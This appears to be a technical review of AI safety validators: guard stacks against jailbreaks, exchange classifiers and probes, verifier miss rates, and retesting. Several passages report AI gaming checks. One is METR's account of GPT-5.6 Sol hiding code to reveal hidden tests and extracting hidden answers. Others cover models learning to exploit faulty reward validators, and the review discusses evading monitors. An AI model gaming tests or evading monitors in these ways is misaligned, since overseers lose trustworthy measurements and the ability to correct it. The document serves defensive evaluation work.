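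The figures are also averages over five very different attacks. With all four guards running, one attack still succeeded on 53 of 100 requests to Vicuna and 50 of 100 to GPT-3.5, while none of the others succeeded on more than 6. It accounts for about 10.3 of the 12.4 points that remained. Multiplying the guards' results separately for each attack, then averaging, predicts cuts of 83.6%, 87.4% and 87.4% for two, three and four guards, very close to what Luo and Han measured.

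The close match is partly luck, since the predictions are too low for some attacks and too high for others. Still, it suggests that much of the shortfall comes from a weakness that all four guards share. The overlap is clearer when each request gets only three attempts. On GPT-3.5, GuardReasoner alone cut the hardest attack's success rate from 86% to 60%, but adding it to Llama Guard and WildGuard cut the rate only from 27% to 26%.

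### Guards at different stages

Luo and Han found that four guards worked better when some checked the prompt and the others checked the output. The table compares some of the combinations they tested. Answer quality is the change in how often a model judge preferred the system's answers over a reference model's when both responded to ordinary instructions. Guards can't rewrite an answer, so any quality lost by a stack made only of guards comes from blocking harmless requests.

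| Stack | Cut in attack success | Answer quality | Parameters added | Delay added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two output guards | 83.7% | −7.4% | 15.0 billion | 0.13 s |
| Three output guards | 86.7% | −8.9% | 23.0 billion | 1.85 s |
| Two prompt guards (Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard) | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |
| Two prompt guards (Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard) and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
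| The same prompt guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |

The fourth stack has as many guards as the full set of output guards, but attacks succeeded less than half as often against it (5.4% compared with 12.4%), and it reduced answer quality less. One of its guards is much larger than the others, so the placement may not explain the whole difference.

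However, the results for individual attacks show that the two stages compensated for each other's weaknesses. The prompt guards alone let one attack succeed on about half of the requests, and the output guards alone let a different attack succeed on about 55%. With both pairs running, the first attack's success rate fell to 4% and the second's to between 16% and 20%. The output guards added almost nothing against the second attack, so most of the gain came from blocking the first, which the prompt guards often missed.

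The safety reminder is an instruction added to the user's prompt, so it changes what the generator writes and isn't a validator. It cut attack success by only 18.1% on its own. In a stack with two prompt guards and three output guards, it cut the hardest attack's success from 15–19% to about 5%. Changing what the generator writes can therefore help where more guards would mostly duplicate each other's results.

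An extra guard can add little protection and a lot of delay. Adding GuardReasoner to the other two output guards raised the cut from 83.7% to 86.7%, but the delay they added rose from 0.13 to 1.85 seconds. The two prompt guards in the third stack also achieved 86.7%, with less than a third of the parameters and no measurable delay.

Luo and Han repeated the test on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 mostly different harmful requests. The last three stacks in the table cut attack success by 84.8% to 100%. But on Gemini, the largest stack was only 0.2 points better than the four-guard stack, and the pair of prompt guards still let one attack succeed on 57% of requests.

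On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the pair of prompt guards blocked 1.2%, and the two larger stacks blocked 7.2% to 8.0%. On ordinary instructions, however, the pair of prompt guards reduced answer quality the most on both models. A team would therefore need to test the stacks on its own harmless traffic to tell which will bother its users least.

### Attacks aimed at the stack

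Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on unguarded models, used only single prompts, and didn't redesign the attacks to get past the guards. A determined attacker may do much better.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, using attacks that search for a way past each defence. One guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%, and another safeguard cut it to 65%. The other five had no measurable effect, although some of them had blocked simpler attacks well. One filter stopped every prompt of one kind but none of another.

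The strong guard was less reliable than it first looked. A second kind of attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. A stack can thus depend almost entirely on one guard, whose measured strength can depend on which attack the testers used.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the assembled stack. Wherever enough attacks succeeded for a useful comparison, the stack let more through than its members' separate results predicted. It also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. The safeguards with adjustable thresholds had each been set to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, but that rate didn't hold for other harmless prompts. Both target models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems, but the gap between prediction and measurement is a good reason to test a stack as a whole.

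### One classifier that reads the whole exchange

The alternative to adding validators is to improve one, as Anthropic did when it replaced its separate prompt and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the counts used to compare the two designs.

Anthropic paid people to attack each system and counted serious failures. A serious failure was an attack that got answers to at least six of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The old pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000.

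The developers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, so the new classifier's gains didn't come simply from being stricter. Matching the refusal rates matters because a classifier that reads more doesn't always block more. In Luo and Han's tests, WildGuard cut attack success by 79.9% when it read only the prompt and by 70.8% when it also read the answer, but the prompt-only version reduced answer quality more.

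The next table includes two later versions of Anthropic's system. The intervals treat serious failures as independent, rare events, which gives a Poisson distribution.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million | 95% interval | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 100% | 0.073% |
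| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

All four intervals overlap. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 25% of the time. At its measured rate, the exchange classifier would need about 1.5 million queries to produce as many failures as the old pair had.

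The three newer systems all read the whole exchange, and together they failed 8 times in 993,000 queries. A difference this large from the old pair would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence that the change helped, but it is still not strong. Attackers learn from their earlier attempts, so the queries aren't independent. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the payments and half of the test questions before testing the last two.

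Four of the 13 attacks on the old pair worked on all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier's larger size may explain part of the difference.

### Cheaper checking through escalation

The third system in the table runs a small exchange classifier on all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times its size. It had the same failure rate as the single exchange classifier and used 5.4 times less compute. Most of that saving came from a newer base model and more efficient software, which cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of about three. Escalation accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

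The larger classifier can't catch what the small one misses, so Anthropic set the small one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known attacks. The paid attackers found no attack that drew out answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the programme did find one, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the failure counts understate what the most capable attackers can do.

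The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the generator's internal activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. This design used about one fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Attackers found one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. Anthropic chose the weights for combining scores on the same data it used to compare the pairs, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier, so reusing the data probably had little effect.

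Over a month of real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. Most of that reduction came before the exchange classifier and the probe were added, since Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old pair refused only 0.073%. The final system flagged more traffic than either of the two systems before it. These figures include correct refusals, so they don't give the false-alarm rates.

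### A stronger validator for a cheaper generator

Some systems use validators to save money. A small model answers every question, a validator checks the answers, and a more expensive model redoes the ones the validator rejects. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* tested this arrangement on maths problems whose correct answers were known but not given to the validator.

A small model of 7 billion parameters got about 78 of 200 hard problems wrong. As validators, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, or about 33, and GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%, or 4. Both read the same text, so the improvement came from a more capable validator, not from extra context.

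GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. The paper concludes that buying better checking cancels the savings, but most of the replacement cost came from giving hard problems to a weak generator. The counts imply that about 74 of the 92 rejections were correct, and even a perfect validator would have rejected the 78 wrong answers. The stronger validator's false alarms, about 18 of the 122 right answers, added a smaller part of the cost.

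The validator's miss rate also depended on the generator. On easier problems, GPT-4o-mini missed 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters but 55% from a model with 14 billion. The larger model's mistakes were more convincing. A cheap validator that looks adequate with a weak generator can therefore miss most of a better one's errors.

The small model was then trained on the expensive model's answers to the rejected questions, with the aim of improving it over time. Instead, the small models got worse with every expensive model tried, and with repeated training they eventually got every answer wrong. In one run, the true share of wrong answers reaching users moved between 14% and 32%, while the estimate based on the validator's verdicts stayed near 3%.

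That run used only one random seed, so the path of the decline could differ in another run. This matters little because the gap between the estimate and the truth is so large. The gap exists because the estimate includes only the errors that the validator can detect.

### New information or repetition

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) has the most direct comparison between combining different kinds of validators and adding more of the same kind. It tested five validators that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One was a collection of 174 text patterns, and the other four were model judges. The test set had 560 actions that should be blocked.

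Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of bad actions, but they both missed 5.2%. The patterns alone missed more, 13.4%, but the patterns and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang then took each possible set of three judges and added either the fourth judge or the patterns. Across the four sets, the fourth judge blocked a total of 22 bad actions that the other three had not, while the patterns blocked 86. If sending an action to a human also counts as catching it, the totals are 21 and 31, so the patterns' advantage is much smaller when a human is there to review those actions.

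Improving one validator can also leave the combined system no better. Yang extended the patterns to cover more cloud-computing actions, which reduced the patterns' miss rate when used alone from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count. But every set of three judges had already caught the extra actions, so the combined systems caught no more than before.

The patterns' advantage has limits. Yang's main set included actions that the developers had used to tune or correct the patterns, and on a separate set the patterns missed 52.9% of bad actions. A second validator that misses most bad actions adds little, even if its errors are independent of the first's. An attacker who knows the patterns could also word an action to avoid them.

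The same distinction explains most of the other studies' results. The third and fourth output guards mainly repeated earlier verdicts, while prompt guards, output guards and probes each caught some attacks that the others missed. The exchange classifier probably gained from seeing more, although its size may have helped too. GPT-4.1 is the main exception, because it caught far more errors than GPT-4o-mini with no more information. Before adding a second validator that reads the same text, a team should therefore check whether one stronger validator would catch more for the same money.

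## Testing a validator when outputs are selected or trained to pass it

Teams usually measure a validator's miss rate on outputs that weren't selected or trained to pass it. But many systems generate several candidates and keep one that passes, or train the generator until more of its outputs pass. Both methods tend to find the bad outputs that the validator accepts, so the measured miss rate understates how often bad outputs get through.

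### The ceiling on selection

Suppose a generator answers 30% of questions correctly, and a validator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 27% of all answers are right and accepted (0.3 × 0.9), and 14% are wrong and accepted (0.7 × 0.2). The validator accepts 41% of answers in total, and 66% of those are right (0.27 / 0.41).

Now suppose the system generates $N$ candidates for each question and submits a random one of those the validator accepts. It has nothing to submit only if the validator rejects all $N$, which happens with probability $0.59^N$. Otherwise its answer is right 66% of the time, because a random choice among accepted candidates uses no information beyond the verdicts. With $r$ for the share of candidates that are right and accepted, and $s$ for the share accepted, Iyengar gives the chance of success as

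$$S_N = \frac{r}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The table applies this formula to the example.

| Candidates | At least one is right | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| 3 | 66% | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| 10 | 97% | 65.5% | 34% | 0.5% |
| Limit for any number | 100% | 65.9% | 34.1% | 0% |

The validator accepts 20% of wrong answers in every row, but the share of questions that end with a wrong answer rises from 14% to 34% because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong one to pass. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting nothing would be better.

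The ceiling is lower if some questions are much harder than others. Suppose the generator gets half of the questions right 60% of the time and never gets the other half right. It still averages 30%, and a test with one output per question would give the same error rates for the validator as before. But with ten candidates per question, the system submits a wrong answer to 89% of the impossible questions. Only 46% of its submissions are right, and the share of all questions it answers correctly levels off at 44%.

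In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in code. Their validator was the original test suite for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and they used a much larger test suite to decide which programs were correct. The generators solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so further attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. One such program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

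Stroebl and colleagues then counted each wrong program as a loss four times as large as the gain from a correct one. With this weighting, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing cost nothing.

A system can also select without a separate validator by submitting the most common answer, which is called majority voting. Iyengar examined up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 problems from the maths benchmark MATH. The model produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of majority voting stopped rising at about 43%. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems, so even when it found a right answer to one of them, a wrong answer was more common.

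Choosing the candidate with the highest validator score can be more or less accurate than having model judges choose, depending on the benchmark. Iyengar tested this with scores from Weaver, which combines many weak validators. With 4 to 64 candidates, the top-scoring answer on MATH-500 was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when model judges chose. On GPQA's science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when a single judge call chose.

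### Stronger generators and fixed tests

The ceiling also depends on which generator the validator checks. Iyengar compared 17 generators on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The tests generally missed a larger share of wrong programs from more capable generators, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between miss rate and ability. The correlation was 0.95 for ten generators on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. The tests were the same for every generator, so the difference came from the programs.

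Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the programs that pass. Both measures are higher for stronger generators.

A strong generator's accepted programs can be wrong less often than a weak one's, even if the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes, because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Suppose the tests accept every right program. If a weak generator is right 10% of the time and the tests miss 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong generator is right 90% of the time and the tests miss 31% of its wrong programs, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong generator's remaining mistakes are probably subtler.

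This also limits how far a weak generator can improve by making more attempts. If its accepted programs are right less often than a strong generator's first attempts, no number of attempts will let it catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

Validators that return a score may be easier to correct than test suites that return only pass or fail, because their thresholds can be reset. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers, to compare wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, because its answers received higher scores overall. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's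 wrong answers, about what chance would give.

Model validators can show the same decline as test suites. Gupta and Joshi describe one that checks answers without a reference solution. Its catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the generator became stronger.

### Could a weak model check everything?

These results are relevant to a hopeful argument about controlling very capable AI. The forum post *Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!* proposes having a cheap language model read everything a superintelligent system writes, including its intermediate working, and stopping the system as soon as the cheap model detects text leading towards harmful behaviour.

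The author presents the idea as tentative and rests it on three premises:

- A language model writes one token at a time, and no single step is superintelligent.
- The model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text it has written.
- If several models work together, any dangerous behaviour of the whole system appears in the text of at least one of them.

If all three hold, the system can't plan to deceive the validator without writing down part of the plan, which the validator would read before the system could act on it. The author expects a GPT-3-level model to be a good enough validator. At worst, the validator would need to be as capable as the generator, which would double the cost.

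One commenter rejected all three premises, arguing first that a single step may already be superhuman in some respects, since even early language models were far better than people at predicting the next token. Second, developers add memory through retrieval and further training, and a system can also store information in its surroundings. Third, people often don't understand how parts behave in combination, even when they understand each part well. The author replied that tools and added memory still exchange information with the model as text, which the validator can read.

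Another commenter asked how a weaker model could check a new drug formula for side effects that might appear years later. The author answered that producing such a formula in a few tokens would violate the first premise, and the commenter replied that the example was meant to cast doubt on that premise. But the objection doesn't depend on a single superintelligent step, because a system could write pages of ordinary-looking chemistry before giving the formula, and the validator would need to understand the chemistry to see the danger.

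The measured miss rates are more direct evidence against the proposal, which relies on a cheap validator continuing to catch bad outputs as the generator improves. GPT-4o's wrong programs passed fixed tests about 20 times as often as Vicuna-7B's. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, GPT-4o-mini missed a much larger share of wrong maths answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. These were ordinary mistakes, with no sign that the generators were trying to deceive anyone.

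None of these experiments tested whether a weak model can recognise an openly stated plan to cause harm, which may be much easier than finding a subtle error. The proposal is therefore more plausible for catching harmful intentions that a system states in plain language than for catching harmful outputs that look like good work. But the system could stop stating those intentions if developers train it to avoid the validator's flags.

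### Selecting with a test and training against it

A thought experiment from debates about AI alignment shows why training models against a test is riskier than using the test to select among them. Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the developer's intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 1,000 models using randomly chosen methods, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned.

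If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another random method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Getting a model that passes takes between five and six attempts on average.

Suppose the developer instead penalises failing the test during training. If a small change would let a misaligned model pass, training will probably make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay near 10%. The test's error rates would no longer apply, because they were measured on models not trained to pass it.

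The 50% figure depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently. They might instead succeed or fail together, because alignment is easy or hard in general. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if one model fails before another passes, the passing model has only a 10% chance of being aligned, and after two failures the chance is about 1%. Anyone who uses a test to select models should therefore record the failed attempts as well as the final pass.

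In practice, selection is rarely purely random, because developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next. This optimizes somewhat against the test, though usually much less than training directly against it does.

### Errors that training reinforces

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the generator writes a group of answers to each problem and the validator gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the adjustment for answer $i$ depends on

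$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If the validator accepts one wrong answer out of eight and rejects the other seven, the wrong answer gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If it accepts all eight, their rewards are equal and the generator learns nothing from them.

Random errors may do little lasting damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But tolerance varies, and a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

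Validator errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because the generator can learn to produce that pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact validator to which they had deliberately added faults. When the validator accepted any answer within a certain margin of the right one, its miss rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the models stopped improving.

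Egashira and colleagues also made the validator accept anything that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model wrote it first and then gave mostly correct working. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct validator, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

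The outcome depended mainly on how often the generator already produced the triggering behaviour and whether answers with that behaviour tended to be better or worse than average. A low initial miss rate was not a reliable sign of safety. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the accepted margin to one side of the right answer, the validator accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training results were worse.

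False alarms usually did less damage. When the validator rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Training took longer, but both models went on to improve at the task.

The faults in those experiments were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi's survey also includes natural ones, and its examples show that training exploits some flaws but not others. One model judge accepted answers because of generic opening phrases, and 94% of outputs from the generator trained against it became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, weak programming tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out tests, and the share of wrong programs that passed the weak tests didn't grow over 800 steps.

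*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied one reason for the difference. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a validator that accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer for each problem. This kept the validator's miss rate constant while they varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of what the validator accepted. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when the validator accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, but rose to 16% when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. All the problems share the model's parameters, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on the others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so.

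The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it isn't firm evidence that training amplified the shared error at that setting. With a higher learning rate, training amplified the error in all ten runs. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors from the validator, and true accuracy after the two repairs differed by up to 38 percentage points. Their model has only about 100,000 parameters, so the effects may differ in size in large models. But the result is a good reason to fix the mistakes that a generator repeats across many tasks before fixing isolated ones.

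Validator errors can also cluster within a training group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined about 25,000 groups of eight answers, each group written by one small model for one problem. The correlation between validator errors within a group was 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strong for answers with fractions or square roots and close to zero for answers with units.

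Comparing each answer with its group's average therefore cancels fewer errors than the group's size suggests. Xin points out that adding validators to a vote doesn't make the answers in a group more varied. A validator that reads fractions correctly could still prevent some of the errors. Part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the problems, since Xin didn't separate that effect from the correlation.

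The remedies so far are partial. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct validator on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent the stalls, but preventing collapse took one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty validator. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers retrained on known exploits. The retraining prevented the collapses seen earlier, but a new search found phrases that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

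### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Exploits can also make a capability measurement nearly meaningless. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup.

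METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
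|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest of the three estimates. That estimate would be too high if some cheating went undetected, and too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long, informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

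All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The measurement thus depended on a second validator, the process for detecting cheating, and the miss rate of that process is hard to establish. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was overt enough to detect. It warned that less visible misbehaviour in a future model might be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

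### Tests to run

The most direct test is to measure misses on the outputs that selection produces. The tester runs the whole system with the planned number of candidates, then has people label a random sample of its submissions. In the example with a 66% ceiling, 300 labelled submissions would estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. Repeating the test with 1, 4 and 16 candidates would show whether accuracy falls as the number rises.

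Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the validator's miss and false-alarm rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. Almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs, which can't reveal errors that the generator later learns to exploit.

The team should also keep at least one validator out of both selection and training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of validators for robots, recommends scoring the same outputs with the training validator and with a panel that the system has never trained against. If the system has improved, both scores should rise. If only the training validator's score rises, the system has probably learned to exploit that validator.

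Such comparisons can show when the problem begins. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward from a logic checker and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tracked this gap at every training step, using a task with exact answers. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately faulty validators while an exact validator scored every output. Most tasks have no exact validator, but a validator too expensive to run on every output could score a sample.

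The held-out validator should work differently from the one used in training, or the same exploit may fool both. In another study in the survey, generators trained against reasoning-model judges also learned to fool the judge reserved for evaluation. Like a reserved test set, a held-out validator becomes less useful each time it is used.

Finally, people should read the highest-scoring outputs, because a random sample contains too few of them. Suppose 1% of outputs receive the top score and half of those are wrong. A random sample of 300 outputs would include about three top-scoring outputs. But a system that submits the highest-scoring of 500 candidates would submit a top-scoring output more than 99% of the time, so about half of its submissions would be wrong. Labelling 50 top-scoring outputs would reveal this error rate.

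Reviewers should note which mistakes recur across tasks, since Li and colleagues found that training was more likely to amplify those. The reviewers' labels may also help to correct the training itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a method that does this with correctness labels from audits of some responses. In a simplified learning problem, the method reduced exploitation of the validator and increased the share of correct answers.

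## Retesting a validator after the model or its inputs change

A validator's measured error rates apply only to the generator, the inputs and the version of the validator that the team tested. After release, bad outputs may become more or less common, the validator may receive new kinds of input, a different generator may replace the old one, or the model inside the validator may be updated. These four changes have different symptoms, and a check that detects one can miss another.

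### A new base rate

When the base rate of bad outputs changes, a validator's results change even if its error rates stay the same. If that rate rises from 1% to 30%, the validator in the first section's example flags 30.5% of outputs instead of 5.9%, and 4.3% of the outputs it accepts are bad instead of 0.1%. The usual sign of a new base rate is a change in the share of outputs flagged, although that can have other causes.

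Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested this on models that sort users' requests into known categories. The system accepts and acts on an answer only if a reliability score passes a threshold, and the target was for at least 90% of accepted answers to be right. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, made up 6.25% of the original data. When their share rose to 30%, only 75.3% of accepted answers were right.

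To repair this, Priye and colleagues resampled the original labelled data to match the new share of out-of-scope requests, then recomputed the thresholds. When they used the exact new share, accuracy among accepted answers rose to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When the system had to estimate the change, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were right, which is below the target.

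Resampling the old requests needs no new labels, but it assumes that only the mix of requests has changed. It won't help enough if the new out-of-scope requests are also harder to recognise than the old ones.

### New kinds of input

Many systems look up documents related to a request and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A guard that checks the whole prompt then also checks the documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards by adding harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests and counting how often the guards' verdicts changed.

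The passages didn't make any request less harmful, so no verdict should have changed. On average, 10.9% changed, and 72% of those changes replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable and changed 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them for the worse, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points.

When the guards judged a response together with the prompt, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Llama Guard 4 was now the most stable of the three Llama Guards, so you can't predict how a guard will handle responses by testing it on prompts alone. Adding a single document caused most of the changes, and adding more had little further effect. Having the guards reason for longer, or telling them that the prompt contained retrieved documents, helped only slightly.

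A team can easily copy this test because comparing verdicts with and without the new material needs no labels. The share of verdicts that change measures how unstable the validator is, but someone has to read the affected outputs to tell which verdicts were right.

### A new generator

A new generator can make mistakes that the validator has never had to detect, even if users send the same requests. Stronger generators often raise the miss rate, as the previous section describes. She et al. also found that the guards' stability varied with the language model that wrote the responses.

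Priye and colleagues simulated a closely related change by keeping the requests the same but turning some of the model's confident right answers into wrong ones. Resampling can't fix this because the requests haven't changed. When 5% of the confident right answers became wrong, recomputing the thresholds from fresh labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold met the target, so the system couldn't answer any requests.

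The same problem arises if the generator stays the same but the right answer changes, for example when a medicine gets a new safety warning. In either case, the problem may go unnoticed until someone labels recent outputs.

### An update to the model inside the validator

Probes are especially vulnerable to updates because they read the activations of another model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, researchers trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. The table shows four of the 18 tests.

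| Update | False-alarm rate afterwards | Catch rate before | Catch rate afterwards | AUC before | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 15.1% | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | About 3% | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | About 1.2% | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | About 0.05% | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

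The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests. In another, shown in the last row of the table, it fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the probe caught half as many cases as before. Yet the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, changed by no more than 0.006 in any test.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same. But the threshold is now 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. In the real updates, the spread of the scores also changed. Together, the new mean and spread accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases.

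Most of the large changes came from updates that turned a base model into one trained to follow instructions. Those tests also used a different prompt format from the others, so the type of update may not be the cause.

A small update isn't necessarily safer than a large one. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one model on three datasets. On every dataset, the false-alarm rate was further from its target after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400. Training on safety data moved the rate much more than training on general instructions. Each result comes from a single training run, but the results don't justify skipping a retest when an update looks minor.

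The false-alarm rate is easy to repair. When the researchers ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold, the rate returned to within about 2% of its target. The catch rate didn't always recover. For the Mistral update in the first row, it fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold.

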